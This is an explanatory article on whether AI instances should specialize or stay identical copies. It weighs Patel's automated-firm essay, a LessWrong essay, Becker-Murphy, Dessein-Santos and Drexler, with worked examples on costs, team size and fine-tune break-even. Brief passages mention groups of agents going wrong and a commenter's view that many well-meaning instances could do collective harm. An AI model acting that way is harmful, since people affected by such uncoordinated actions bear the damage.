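# Specialization and division of labor among AI instances

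## What separates one AI instance from another, and why might all be kept identical?

Specialization among AI systems means dividing work among running models that differ from one another, each suited to only some of the group's tasks. A hospital employs surgeons, pharmacists and accountants because nobody has time to learn all three jobs, and because one surgeon cannot copy a skill directly to another. AI models are software, and whoever holds the files can copy them exactly. A developer with one model that can plan operations, check prescriptions and keep the books can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Whether AI instances would still specialize or would stay identical depends on how the benefits of having different models compare with the drawbacks.

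The systems are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and programming assistants. Such a model consists almost entirely of billions or even trillions of numbers, which engineers call its weights. The computer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have given a better answer. The trained model's abilities, from French to bookkeeping, depend on these weights, so copying the weights is enough to copy the model.

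An instance is one running copy of a model. A popular service runs many instances at once from the same weights. They differ in their context, which is the text and other data available to each one, such as the operator's instructions, the user's question, or notes from earlier work. The context window limits how many tokens an instance can take in at once. Developers usually leave the weights fixed while an instance works, so whatever it learns is lost with the context unless a program saves it.

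A developer can also take a finished general model and train it further, for example on customs law, which produces a second set of weights. Both the process and the resulting model are called a fine-tune. An adapter serves the same purpose while training far fewer numbers. The base weights stay frozen, and training produces a small set of extra numbers that modify their effect. In the common low-rank kind, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights is the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. The original table holds about 16.8 million numbers, and the two thin tables together hold 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many.

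A specialist is a model or instance adapted to a narrow range of tasks, and a generalist is one meant for the whole range. Suppose a customs model and a payroll model start from the same base. If a developer keeps training the customs model on its own work for years and passes none of the changes to the payroll model, the two become separate lineages.

### How far apart two instances can be

Suppose a freight company runs two instances, one on customs paperwork and one on payroll software. They could differ in anything from the document now open to the basic design of the network. The company can remove a difference by discarding whatever made an instance distinctive or by copying it to every other instance, and these two options take very different amounts of resources.

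| Where the two differ | To discard the difference | To give it to every instance |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Close the session | Paste in the text, and pay for each instance to process it |
| Instructions and tools | Swap a text file, change some permissions | The same, if the owners of the tools agree |
| Lasting memory (saved notes and files) | Delete or disconnect the files | Copy the files, then search them, since they may outgrow the context window |
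| Adapter | Unload a small file | Load it everywhere, though two adapters trained apart may disturb each other |
| Full weights | Reload the original weights | Replace every copy, or combine the separate changes by further training or arithmetic |
| Architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers) | Switch to the other model | Train one model on the other's outputs, or train again from the start |

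Discarding is easy in every row if somebody kept the original, but it loses whatever the instance had learned. Sharing gets harder with each row, and in the last row the two sets of weights no longer correspond number for number, so they cannot be averaged.

The differences in the first three rows leave the weights unchanged. They are the purest form of role differentiation, since the same model does different duties because of what surrounds it. Even with the same weights and context, two instances may write different answers, because most systems pick each token partly by chance. "Identical" here therefore means that the instances have the same probability of giving each possible answer.

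### The case for keeping them the same

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes what copying could do to a company. *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (January 2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, shared the essay as "important throughout". Patel gives it a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a human can. He imagines Google with a million AI software engineers equivalent to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers, with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact.

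The first advantage is cost. A firm has to pay to train each human engineer, but it pays to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. Patel concludes that a firm could therefore afford to give its AI workers extremely deep educations, including doctorates in every relevant field, decades of business cases and close knowledge of the company's own code. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and a million copies run. Each copy's share of the training cost is $1,000. If the million copies were instead divided among ten models for ten occupations, each trained from scratch at the same price, each copy's share would be $10,000.

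By the same arithmetic, specialists that share a base model cost much less. Ten fine-tunes at $1 million apiece add $10 million, or $10 per copy. Spreading a fixed cost over many copies is therefore a strong argument against building separate models from scratch but a weak one against fine-tuning, and it weakens further as the number of copies rises. Patel uses this reasoning both for and against specialization. He thinks it makes sense for copies to be highly specialized because a firm can spread the cost of specialist knowledge over all the copies that use it.

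A second argument, from transfer, does not weaken with scale in that way. Training on one task often improves performance on another, as practice in programming might help with logical reasoning. If the training data is split among ten specialists, each one loses the benefit it would have gained from the other nine's data. Training on one task can also make a model worse at another, which is called interference. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relies heavily on transfer and recommends spending as much computing power as possible, on as much data as possible, on "one mega model". It cites what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general methods given more computation tend to beat designs built on human expertise. According to the essay, every few months somebody announces a specialized system that beats the leading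 general models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and a few months later the next general model overtakes it while also improving at everything else.

The evidence offered is the claim that the leading companies' general models are the best available at virtually every task AI can do well, with minor exceptions such as the board game Go. No figures accompany the claim. The comparison is also uneven, because companies spend the most on their general models. When a general model beats a specialist built on a small fraction of its budget, the result does not show how well a specialist would have done with the same budget.

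The same essay also argues from idealized models of intelligence, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, that many minds can be combined into one that is almost as good at any task as the best of them. The proof for prediction is short. If we average the probabilities from 1,000 predictors with equal weight, the average assigns the data at least a thousandth of the probability that the best predictor assigned. The combined predictor's total loss therefore exceeds the best one's by at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, however long the data run, which is negligible over a library's worth of text. But it has to run all 1,000 predictors on every token, and saving compute is most of what makes specialists attractive. A real network may fit a thousand skills into far less space by letting them share parts, but only experiments can show whether it does.

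The third advantage is that instances can share what they learn after they start work. Patel imagines a "mega-Sundar", a central AI named for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which sends out copies of itself and absorbs what each one sees, down to single customer conversations and engineering decisions. His model for this is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. Unlike a human chief executive, who gets filtered reports, the central AI would get the experience itself, through written summaries, the numerical states inside the network, or direct edits to the weights. If an instance in Lagos discovered why a customs form keeps failing, all the others could learn it too. Such a population is a pooled mind, meaning many instances that share one set of weights and regularly combine what they have learned. How well they can combine it is a separate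 technical question, and Patel offers no mechanism beyond summaries, network states and weight edits.

Identical workers can also stand in for one another, and queueing theory can estimate how much waiting this saves. Suppose two machines are each busy 80 percent of the time, with jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If one machine accepts only customs jobs and the other only payroll, the average wait is four times the average job length. If both accept either kind, the wait falls to about 1.8 times the average job length. The benefit is moderate, since specialists that worked 16 percent faster than generalists would finish jobs just as soon, including the wait. A firm with thousands of machines for each trade would benefit very little, because a group that large usually has a machine free.

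Patel extends interchangeability from single workers to whole teams. He suggests that a firm could copy a team that had worked well and set it on a thousand projects at once. The firm would then be copying a combination of complementary skills. Each of the thousand identical teams may contain five different members, so the ease of copying does not by itself mean that the members of a team should be alike.

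The last advantage is mutual understanding. People have to put their thoughts into words, which listeners can misunderstand. Two instances with the same weights could instead exchange latent representations, the long lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. These have the same meaning in both instances, but would not in a model trained separately. Patel expects copies to communicate in this form, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He partly retracts this in a footnote, where he says firms may prefer to keep messages in discrete tokens because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into an insight. If he is right about tokens, part of the advantage disappears, since a model with quite different weights can also learn to read them.

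He also expects a firm run by copies of one mind to escape the principal-agent problem, which arises when an employee's aims or judgment differ from the employer's. He thinks the problem would get worse between the firm and its outside shareholders. Even inside the firm, copying helps less than he supposes, because shared weights give instances the same dispositions but not the same information. One commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* remarks that an AI with good aims, once specialized into a billion contexts, could do harm collectively while each instance tried to do good.

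### Does economics apply to copies?

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* uses these advantages to attack a whole way of thinking about AI. It responds to a post by Seb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind and gives his personal views at greater length in the podcast episode *Seb Krier on AGI the Coasean Singularity*. Krier had criticized the idea of a single genius model that solves everything. He wrote that running a model costs money, that context windows are finite, and that most innovations come from cooperation and competition among many parties.

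The essay argues that this mistakes a human limitation for a law of intelligence. On this view, economics describes agents who cannot share their internal states, learn slowly and at great expense, lose much of what they know when passing it on, and must negotiate to coordinate. Their abilities are also rivalrous, since a brain busy with law is not available for medicine. Prices, contracts and property rights exist to manage those conditions, and minds that can fork, merge and copy a skill like a file would have little use for them. If the essay is right, it is unclear why such minds "would remain separate enough to need trade", and the closest analogy is a hive mind.

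Copying does remove some items on that list. A skill in a file is not rivalrous, since using it in one place doesn't prevent its use in another, and a finished model can be copied without repeating its learning. But the chips that run the skill are as rivalrous as any brain, because an instance working on customs forms occupies hardware that payroll could have used. This is Krier's point about the cost of running models, and nothing in the essay removes that cost. A planner with perfect knowledge of every instance would still have to decide which jobs should get the hardware and whether a smaller, narrower model could do some of them for less.

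Patel does not expect every AI worker to be the same. Mega-Sundar's copies would be distilled, meaning that the firm trains smaller models to reproduce what the large one does, and each would be specialized for its job. A data center operator, for example, would have a deep technical understanding of every component in the cluster. Patel guesses that the copies would differ in complex skills and tacit knowledge, which seem to take up many weights, and would share most facts, which take up few. Llama-7B, a small model with 7 billion weights, already holds more information about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert does. If human-level intelligence needs over a trillion weights, a fact store of that size would take up less than 0.7 percent of them, so there is little reason to remove it from a copy that works as a plumber. Patel compares this to the body, where every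 cell carries the full DNA but uses only part of it. He supports the claim about facts with the Llama example, but presents the claim that skills take up many weights as a hunch.

### The argument over context

The most useful objection to *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* is a comment by a reader, chasmani, who argued that the essay confuses capability with context. However powerful a model is, it needs knowledge of the particular job, and supplying that knowledge through training or a prompt makes it a specialist. Because resources are limited, different problems will get different contexts, leading to many specialized intelligences rather than the single one the essay predicted.

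The author replied that job context is small. Most people become competent in a new post within six months to three years, and much of that time goes on skills general to the profession, which the AI would already have. The rest is mainly learning who the clients and colleagues are and what they want, which an instance could pass on as a summary. Other commenters were less sure. One pointed out that pasted context eventually fills the receiving instance's context window, and that training a model continually on new experience can erase old abilities. Another commenter (or perhaps the same one) expected that a single model would be able to learn any job quickly, but that no single model would hold all the jobs at once. The commenter thought the answer would depend on whether important new contexts multiply faster than a model can absorb them, and guessed that they do, indefinitely, though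 neither side offered measurements.

The author distinguishes two kinds of context: knowing which job to do, which any machine needs to perform well, and the experience that makes a worker good at that job. The author thinks a single model can hold the experience for both customs and payroll and switch between them as the task requires, that this already happens in part, and that it will extend to nearly all human jobs.

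The two sides are largely describing different rows of the table. Chasmani is right that instances on different jobs differ, and no plausible technology will change that. The author is right that a difference in context alone doesn't create a second kind of mind, because the customs instance can become the payroll instance as soon as somebody changes its context. They disagree about how much experience fits into a context or shared weights, and how much would need separate weights.

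Another comment pointed out that switching cannot supply secret context that other instances of the same model do not have, such as a company's internal documents, an instance's own chain of reasoning, or a user's stated preferences. The commenter thought this could bring back the world of many separate agents that the essay dismisses. Technically, this difference is among the easiest to remove, since it consists of text. But a bank that lets an AI read its loan files will not allow those files to reach the instance advising a rival bank, even if both run on the same weights. Faster copying does not help, because the bank withholds permission. The weights could also differ if the bank trains an adapter on its files and keeps that private too, which is one reason some writers expect competing firms to sustain several lineages.

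Few people in this debate dispute that instances will have different contexts. The open question is whether they should also differ in their adapters or weights, and by how much. A specialist with its own adapter or weights has to outperform a generalist that has the same instructions, tools and notes, and by enough to outweigh the extra training, the lost transfer, and the difficulty of passing work and lessons between models that no longer match.

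## Why do identical workers specialize, and does the reason survive copying?

People can specialize even if they start out the same. In Adam Smith's pin factory, one worker draws out the wire, another straightens it and another cuts it, though any of them could have learned any of the jobs. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) models workers who start out identical and become different only through what they learn. Each worker has limited time, so an hour spent learning one task can't be spent on the others. Instances of one AI model also start out identical, but they don't each have to spend time learning, so it isn't obvious that Becker and Murphy's model gives them any reason to specialize.

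### Becker and Murphy's model

The team must perform a continuous range of tasks to make the product, and the task with the lowest output limits the output of the whole team. For example, a factory that makes enough engines for 100 cars but enough doors for only 60 can ship only 60 cars. Each worker has one unit of time to divide among their tasks, and they split the time for each task between learning it and doing it. Output per hour of doing a task is proportional to H^γ T^θ, where H is general knowledge, such as schooling and science, and T is the time spent learning that task. The exponents γ and θ measure how much H and T raise output.

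In a team of n workers, each takes on 1/n of the tasks and has n times as much time for each one as a person who does everything alone. Whatever the size of the team, it is best to spend a share θ/(1 + θ) of the time on learning, which is a third if θ is 0.5. Working time per task therefore grows in proportion to n, and output per hour grows in proportion to n^θ. The team's output is proportional to the product of the two, and dividing by the n workers gives the output of each:

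B = A · H^γ · n^θ

where A is a constant. If θ is 0.5, a worker in a team of four produces twice as much as one who works alone. Four people working alone would each learn every task, and learn it poorly. Four specialists spend the same total time on learning, but nobody learns a task that a colleague already covers, so they learn each one four times as thoroughly.

By itself, this formula would put everyone in the market into one team, so only the number of people would limit specialization, which is roughly what Smith believed. Becker and Murphy think coordination usually limits it sooner. In a larger team, members have more reason to shirk, more of them can hold up the work to demand a larger share, and misleading messages do more damage. The model therefore subtracts a coordination cost per worker, C(n), from B. The team should grow until one more member would add as much to C as to B.

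Suppose that A · H^γ equals 100, θ is 0.5, and each worker loses an amount c for every member of the team, so that C = c · n. Net output per worker is then 100√n − cn. Adding one member raises each worker's gross output by about 50/√n and each worker's loss by c. These two amounts are equal when n = (50/c)².

| Case | Best team size | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 25 | 250 |
| c = 5 | 100 | 500 |
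| c = 10, but A · H^γ = 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

At c = 10, a person working alone would net 90 and a team of 100 would net nothing. Halving the coordination cost or doubling the contribution of general knowledge makes the best team four times as large. Becker and Murphy use the effect of knowledge to explain why jobs have become narrower over time. They report that probably no more than 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75 percent of American physicians in the years before they wrote.

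Becker and Murphy support their view mostly with examples. Most pediatricians treat every childhood illness, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would otherwise have to take a sick child to several doctors. Some pediatricians still specialize in liver disease or cancer, because these require so much knowledge. More people take degrees in both law and economics than in both medicine and economics, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment than a law degree. Becker and Murphy concede that a defender of Smith could explain many such examples by market size, so the examples do little to settle what limits specialization. Both sides agree that workers become more productive when they concentrate on fewer tasks, but this may not hold for workers that can be copied.

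### What changes when a developer can copy the skill

Becker and Murphy wrote about people, so applying their equations to AI extends their paper, but it requires changing only one assumption. Each person has to spend their own time learning a skill, whereas a developer trains a skill into a model once and every copy then has it.

In the example, each member of the team of 25 spends a third of the time learning and produces 500 before coordination costs. Suppose a developer collects the skills of all 25 in one model. A copy of it spends no time learning and is equally good at every task, so it produces 750 whether it handles all the tasks or only a twenty-fifth of them. B is therefore the same for every team size. Becker and Murphy note in passing that if B did not depend on n, one-member teams would be best as long as C rose with n. A copy working alone nets 740, nearly three times as much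 as the human specialist. Somebody still has to do the learning, which takes about as much time as eight workers have (a third of 25), but a million copies can share the result.

With one-member teams, a million copies could still work side by side, each doing whole jobs from start to finish. The result also doesn't rule out splitting a large job among copies to finish it sooner, since the model is about output per worker and doesn't include deadlines. For example, two instances with the same weights could each draft half of a manual, dividing the labor without specializing.

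The result depends on B being exactly flat. Copying might also make coordination much easier, since instances of one model have no separate careers to protect and may understand each other unusually well. Suppose that copying reduced θ from 0.5 to 0.05, so that specialization added very little, but also reduced c from 10 to 0.1. The best team would then have about 61 members, and each would net about 117, which is 17 percent more than the 99.9 for a copy working alone. So if even a small benefit from specialization survives copying, easy coordination could support large teams of different specialists.

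The model also assumes that general knowledge makes specialized learning more productive, which is why the best team size grew when knowledge doubled. That seems reasonable for a surgeon who first studied biology. The reverse might be true for AI if a stronger general model needed less specialized training to reach the same standard. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* claims that general models keep overtaking specialized ones. If so, this suggests that general knowledge replaces specialized training. Progress in general models would then make AI workers less specialized, the opposite of what Becker and Murphy found for doctors.

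### What would bring the gain back

A limit on how much one model can learn would restore the original formula almost exactly, with weights in place of hours. Suppose a model has a fixed number of weights, and its productivity at a task is proportional to the number of weights devoted to it, raised to the power θ. A model that covers 1/n of the tasks can devote n times as many weights to each, so its output is again proportional to n^θ. Becker and Murphy assume that people face a similar limit, because the more they know, the harder they find it to absorb more, and argue that specialization partly offsets this. The gain is smaller if tasks can share weights, as French and Italian presumably can. A developer can also escape the limit by training a larger model, while a person cannot enlarge their brain.

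A larger model costs more to run, however, and that can restore the gain too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model of this, though it is about human jobs. A worker's hourly wage in the model reflects all the skills the job demands, including those not in use at the moment. A broad job avoids passing work between people "at the price of idle skill". In the paper's example, three tasks require skills that cost 3, 1 and 2 an hour, and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Passing the work on takes another 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. Three specialists would cost 18.5 in total, and one worker who did everything would cost 30. The cheapest arrangement, at 18, gives the first two tasks to one worker and the last to another. If passing work on took no time, the three specialists would cost only 9.

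The same example applies to AI if the cost of running a model replaces the wage. If the hourly cost were the same however many skills a model had, one generalist would be cheapest, because it would do everything in 5 hours and three specialists would need 8.5. If each skill added to the running cost as it adds to the wage, the mixed arrangement would still be cheapest. Between these extremes, each model might have a shared cost for the language and reasoning that all three tasks need, plus a cost for its particular skills. The generalist would then be cheapest if the shared cost exceeded four fifths of its total running cost. How running costs actually grow with the number of skills has to be measured, and it depends heavily on the model's design.

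Demirer and colleagues also show why a worker who is better at a task may still not get it. Suppose a person could do a small step in 5 minutes. Requesting and checking an AI attempt takes 10 minutes of the person's time, and one attempt in ten fails, so using AI takes 11.1 minutes on average and the person should do the step. But if AI is already doing the next step, with the same checking time and failure rate, the person can ask it to do both and check only the final result, still in 10 minutes per attempt. Both steps succeed 81 percent of the time, so this takes 12.3 minutes on average, compared with 16.1 if the person does the first step and AI does the second. They find some support for this in data on business processes and occupations, where the steps that AI performs are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. By the same reasoning, a general model might keep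 a step that a specialist would do better, if handing it over would mean another round of checking.

Limited context is a reason for instances to specialize even when their weights are the same. An instance that keeps every client's files in its context window has room for only a little about each. If ten instances split the clients evenly, each has ten times as much room per client. The gain could follow the same formula as before, with tokens in place of hours or weights. But this is only a reason to give instances different contexts, which are easy to swap.

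Workers would also stay specialized if nobody could pool their knowledge. Becker and Murphy quote the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that an economy has to use knowledge "which is not given to anyone in its totality". Hayek thought that prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it in one place. Becker and Murphy add that people acquire specialized knowledge only if they have an incentive to, so a planner can't assume it already exists to be gathered. Copying instances doesn't make it possible to pool secrets, like the bank's loan files, or facts that no instance has found yet.

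### Cheaper communication can make jobs broader

In Becker and Murphy's model, easier coordination always increases specialization as long as B rises with n. Dessein and Santos (2003), in *The Demand for Coordination*, found that easier communication often reduces specialization. They wanted to explain why many firms had recently moved to broader jobs and more teamwork, even though information technology had made it easier to coordinate.

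Becker and Murphy take the cost of coordinating a team of a given size as fixed, whereas Dessein and Santos let the firm choose how much coordination it needs. A firm can make its workers follow a plan, so that their work fits together without discussion, or let them adapt to what they find, though their choices may then clash. Dessein and Santos cite camera designers at Kodak who worked on separate parts from one basic design. The groups improved their parts without telling one another, and the parts then did not fit together.

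In the model, only the worker assigned to a task can see the local conditions that affect it. The worker moves from the standard plan toward the locally best action by a fraction a/(a + b), where a is the importance of adapting and b is the importance of fitting in with the other tasks, multiplied by the number of tasks assigned to other workers and by the chance that a message about the change fails to get through. Suppose there are 12 tasks, adapting has importance 3, and fitting in has importance 1. If each worker has one task and no messages get through, b is 11, and workers move only 21 percent of the way. If each has six tasks and nine in ten messages get through, b is 0.6, and they move 83 percent of the way.

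Dessein and Santos calculate how a firm should organize work as communication becomes easier. In one example with 12 tasks, when the parameter for communication difficulty is above about 1.37, the best choice is complete specialization, with workers who follow the plan closely. Just below that value, the best choice switches abruptly to broad jobs, with a great deal of communication and almost complete freedom to adapt. This happens because once communication is good enough for workers to adapt safely, the firm benefits from letting them adapt more. That creates more changes to coordinate, and the easiest way to coordinate two tasks is to give them to the same person. Below about 0.6, communication is so easy that specialists can adapt and still keep one another informed, so complete specialization is best again. These thresholds come from numbers chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't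 show where real firms or AI systems fall.

In Dessein and Santos's model, specialization returns when communication becomes almost effortless, as it may be between instances of one AI model. This happens only because they assume, as Smith did, that labor costs rise when a worker takes on more kinds of task. An AI model that already has every skill need not have that problem. With enough time and context, one instance can do all 12 tasks, adapting each to local conditions and fitting the others around it without sending any messages. Broad jobs would then be best whenever communication takes any effort at all, which agrees with the result from applying Becker and Murphy's model to copies.

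### Firms that mix people and copies

A recent model does include workers that firms can copy. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind dated October 31, study how people and AI would sort themselves into competing firms. They separate competence, meaning skill at particular tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, meaning the ability to work well with others. In their main example, a firm with m members produces the following amount per member:

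L · e^(φm/(1+m)) · (1+m)^y · 1/(1+m)

L is the firm's competence. The next factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The factor with y represents what members gain by building on one another's work, where y is their average coordination ability, and the last factor represents attention spread over more colleagues. Output per member is highest when m equals φ/(1 − y) − 1. With the paper's value of 1.75 for φ, the best size is 6 when y is 0.75, about 17 when y is 0.9, and 174 when y is 0.99. Once y reaches 1, there is no best size, because output per member keeps rising as the firm grows. L does not appear in the formula for the best size, so greater competence makes a firm more productive without making it larger.

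The paper argues that copies could in principle pass that threshold, because they can hand over their complete working state and pursue a common goal. The measurements it cites put current AI teams well short of it. Its July and September examples of large groups of agents going wrong are part of the same evidence, but the formula would apply to any group whose coordination could be measured.

In the formula, copies also gain as much from dividing work as people do. In the example, AI with average human coordination does best in firms of about seven identical copies. If people gain from dividing work because each then has less to learn, as in Becker and Murphy's model, copies would need some other reason to gain, such as limited context. With a smaller φ, copies might not gain at all. If φ were 0.2, for example, no team would have an advantage in the model unless y were above 0.8.

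To calculate L, Imas and colleagues average the members' skills in each task and take the harmonic mean of the results. For two skills, this is 2 divided by the sum of 1/first and 1/second, so a low skill reduces it sharply. A coder with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing scores 1.8 alone, as does a writer with the reverse. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and scores 5. In the example, six coders in a firm of their own produce 5.0 each, while workers in six-person firms that mix coders and writers produce 13.8 each. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence, and it allows a team of people to outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person working alone.

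A developer might try the same thing with AI by training one model to code and another to write. The paper doesn't show whether this would be worthwhile, because its main economic model assumes "a single type of machine". A firm can rent any number of copies, but their average skills are always those of one copy, so adding more never increases L. People in the economic model benefit from differing partly because it assumes the machines are all alike.

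### Two specialists against two generalists

The harmonic-mean rule extends easily to two kinds of AI. A model with skills of 9 and 3 scores 4.5 alone. If it is paired with a model with skills of 3 and 9, their average skills are 6 and 6, for a score of 6. A generalist with skills of 7 and 7 scores 7, higher than either the single specialist or the pair.

But averaging treats the coder as if it did half the writing, which is odd for a team that can choose who does what. Imas and colleagues also consider a rule under which the firm gives each member the work that makes best use of its skills. The pair's output is then the harmonic mean of its total coding and total writing. The (9, 3) model does all the coding, the (3, 9) model does all the writing, and together they produce 9. Two (7, 7) models, one on each task, produce 7. The specialists now produce 29 percent more, with the same skills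 as before. Which rule is more realistic depends on the work. Software and its manual are fairly easy to divide between a coder and a writer, but a conversation that switches between coding and writing every few seconds is not.

The comparison is also unfair to the specialists, because the generalist has more skill in total. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026), which models many developers building AI agents, describes two ways to give generalists and specialists equal budgets. The simpler one adds up the skills, so every unit uses the same amount of the budget. The paper's main version adds up their squares, so each further unit of a skill uses more than the last. The paper argues that improving an already capable system can take much more data, computation and engineering. The (7, 7) model needs a larger budget than the (9, 3) model by either measure, at 14 against 12 for the sum and 98 against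 90 for the sum of squares.

| Team of two | Score if skills are averaged | Output if each does its best task |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) and (3, 9) | 6 | 9 |
| Two (7, 7) generalists | 7 | 7 |
| Two generalists on the same budget, adding skills: (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Two generalists on the same budget, adding squares: (6.7, 6.7) | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The figures can be compared only within a column. With equal budgets, the specialists tie at best under averaging, but lead by 34 to 50 percent when each model is assigned to its best task. That lead doesn't account for the overhead of dividing the work and recombining the results. *The Wealth of Agents* also leaves this out of its comparison, and acknowledges that the overhead can cancel the gain from combining specialists.

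The table gives every worker its own budget. This fits people but not copies, because a developer who wants two AI workers can train one model and run it twice. Developing the two specialists costs 24 in total if cost is the sum of the skill levels, or 180 if it is the sum of their squares. A single model with a skill of 9 in both tasks costs only 18 or 162, because the developer no longer pays for each specialist's weaker skill. Two copies of it produce 9, the same as the two specialists. They don't have to cooperate, since each can spend half its time on each task and produce 4.5 alone.

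Both rules leave out transfer, which would make the (9, 9) model cheaper to develop, and interference, which would make it more expensive. Unless interference is strong, the specialists' most likely remaining advantage is that they are cheaper to run. If they lose a tenth of their output in passing work between them, they are the better buy only if each copy of the (9, 9) model costs at least 11 percent more to run than a specialist.

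## When is a set of specialists cheaper than one large model?

A specialist can be smaller than a generalist, which makes it cheaper to train and run. Eric Drexler's essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) bases an economic case for specialists on these savings. Drexler had argued in a 2019 report that general intelligence could come from many coordinated AI services.

### One large model or a hundred small ones

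During training, every token passes through the network, so the computing required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens. A larger model also needs more data to make good use of its size. If data grows in proportion to parameters, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computing to train. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

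| Same training budget | One model of 500 billion | 100 models of 50 billion | 10,000 models of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per model | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| Total parameters | 500 billion | 5,000 billion | 50,000 billion |
| Output per dollar when running | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Training tokens for all models | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

Drexler concludes that the small models would together hold 10 to 100 times as much information and produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar. He leaves out the last row, which is a problem for his claim about information. The hundred models need ten times as much data as the large one if no two of them train on the same text, but if they train on mostly the same text, they store mostly the same information.

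The claim also depends on training the small models on little data. Developers often do the opposite, because a small model with extra training can match a larger one that costs more to run. If each 50-billion-parameter model were trained on all 10 trillion tokens, it would cost a tenth as much to train as the large model. The same budget would then cover only ten small models, with 500 billion parameters in total, the same as the large model. Each would still be cheaper to run, although a large model can narrow that gap by using only some of its weights for each token. *MyAG* (2026) notes that such a model may still need a lot of memory to hold the unused weights.

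Drexler expects large models to remain, but as orchestrators, which split up a task, assign the parts to other models and combine the results. He describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by branching specialized fields, and thinks a set of models should have the same shape. Orchestrators would specialize in understanding the request, keeping track of context and high-level reasoning, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty". They would need enough knowledge to request the right work from other models, but not enough to do that work themselves. Drexler compares them to the prime contractor on an aircraft, who relies on suppliers for the parts.

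Drexler also concedes that computing is only part of the cost. Somebody has to decide where a specialist model would be useful, collect its training data, judge its output and recognize its limits. The people with the knowledge to do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and they rarely know how to train models. Choosing the right specialist and passing context to it also add to the cost. Drexler thinks these costs explain why companies have kept building larger general models, and he expects them to fall as AI systems help to develop specialists and to choose between them. His evidence that this is already happening is weak, because the figures for savings in practice come from an AI-written summary that he did not check, and he asks readers not to cite them.

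### What every specialist has to know

A customs model and a payroll model both need to read English, follow instructions and do arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that every specialist needs the same core of 30 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter models could not hold this core, and a 50-billion-parameter model would have 20 billion parameters left for its specialty. A hundred of the larger specialists would hold 2,000 billion specialized parameters plus the shared core, or 2,030 billion distinct parameters in all. That is about 4 times as many as the single large model has, whereas Drexler's count gives 10 times as many.

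If training compute grows with the square of a model's size, total distinct knowledge is greatest when each specialist is twice the size of the core. Very small specialists use nearly all their parameters for the core, and large ones take so much compute that only a few can be trained.

| Shared core | Best specialist size | Number the budget buys | Distinct parameters | Compared with one 500-billion model |
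|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 1,275 | 8,932 billion | 18 times |
| 30 billion | 60 billion | 69 | 2,100 billion | 4.2 times |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 6 | 700 billion | 1.4 times |
| 250 billion | 500 billion | 1 | 500 billion | the same |

So Drexler's argument holds only if the core is fairly small. Patel's example of Llama-7B, which contains more knowledge of most subjects than a non-expert has, makes a core of 7 billion parameters plausible if the core is mostly facts. Judgment may take more parameters and may be harder to separate from specialized knowledge. The number of distinct parameters is only a rough measure of useful knowledge.

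### When a fine-tune pays for itself

A developer can avoid paying for the core again by fine-tuning a model that already has it, which Drexler mentions as a way around some of the costs of specialization. Fine-tuning has a fixed cost for data, training and testing, but it saves money on each query if it lets a small model replace a large one. The number of queries needed to break even is the fixed cost divided by the saving per query.

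Suppose a company pays $0.003 per query for a general model. A fine-tuned small model would cost $0.001 per query, plus $200,000 to prepare. It saves $0.002 per query, so it must handle 100 million queries to recover the $200,000. At 500,000 queries a day, that takes 200 days. If a better general model replaces it after 180 days, the company loses $20,000.

Anything that reduces the saving per query raises the number of queries needed to break even. If the general model's price falls to $0.002, the fine-tune needs 200 million queries to break even. It also needs 200 million if the general model has to redo a third of the small model's answers, and it never breaks even if the general model has to redo two thirds. But the company can reuse its data and tests when a better base model appears. If updating the fine-tune costs $20,000, the next version needs only 10 million queries to break even.

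### Handing the easy work to small models

In 2026, most of the evidence on saving money with small models comes from agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for language models, cites two 2025 estimates by Peter Belcak and colleagues: that serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the large-model calls in three open agent systems. If all the large-model calls cost the same, this would cut the bill by 36 to 68 percent. Making the small models cheaper would save little more, because the remaining large-model calls would make up most of the cost.

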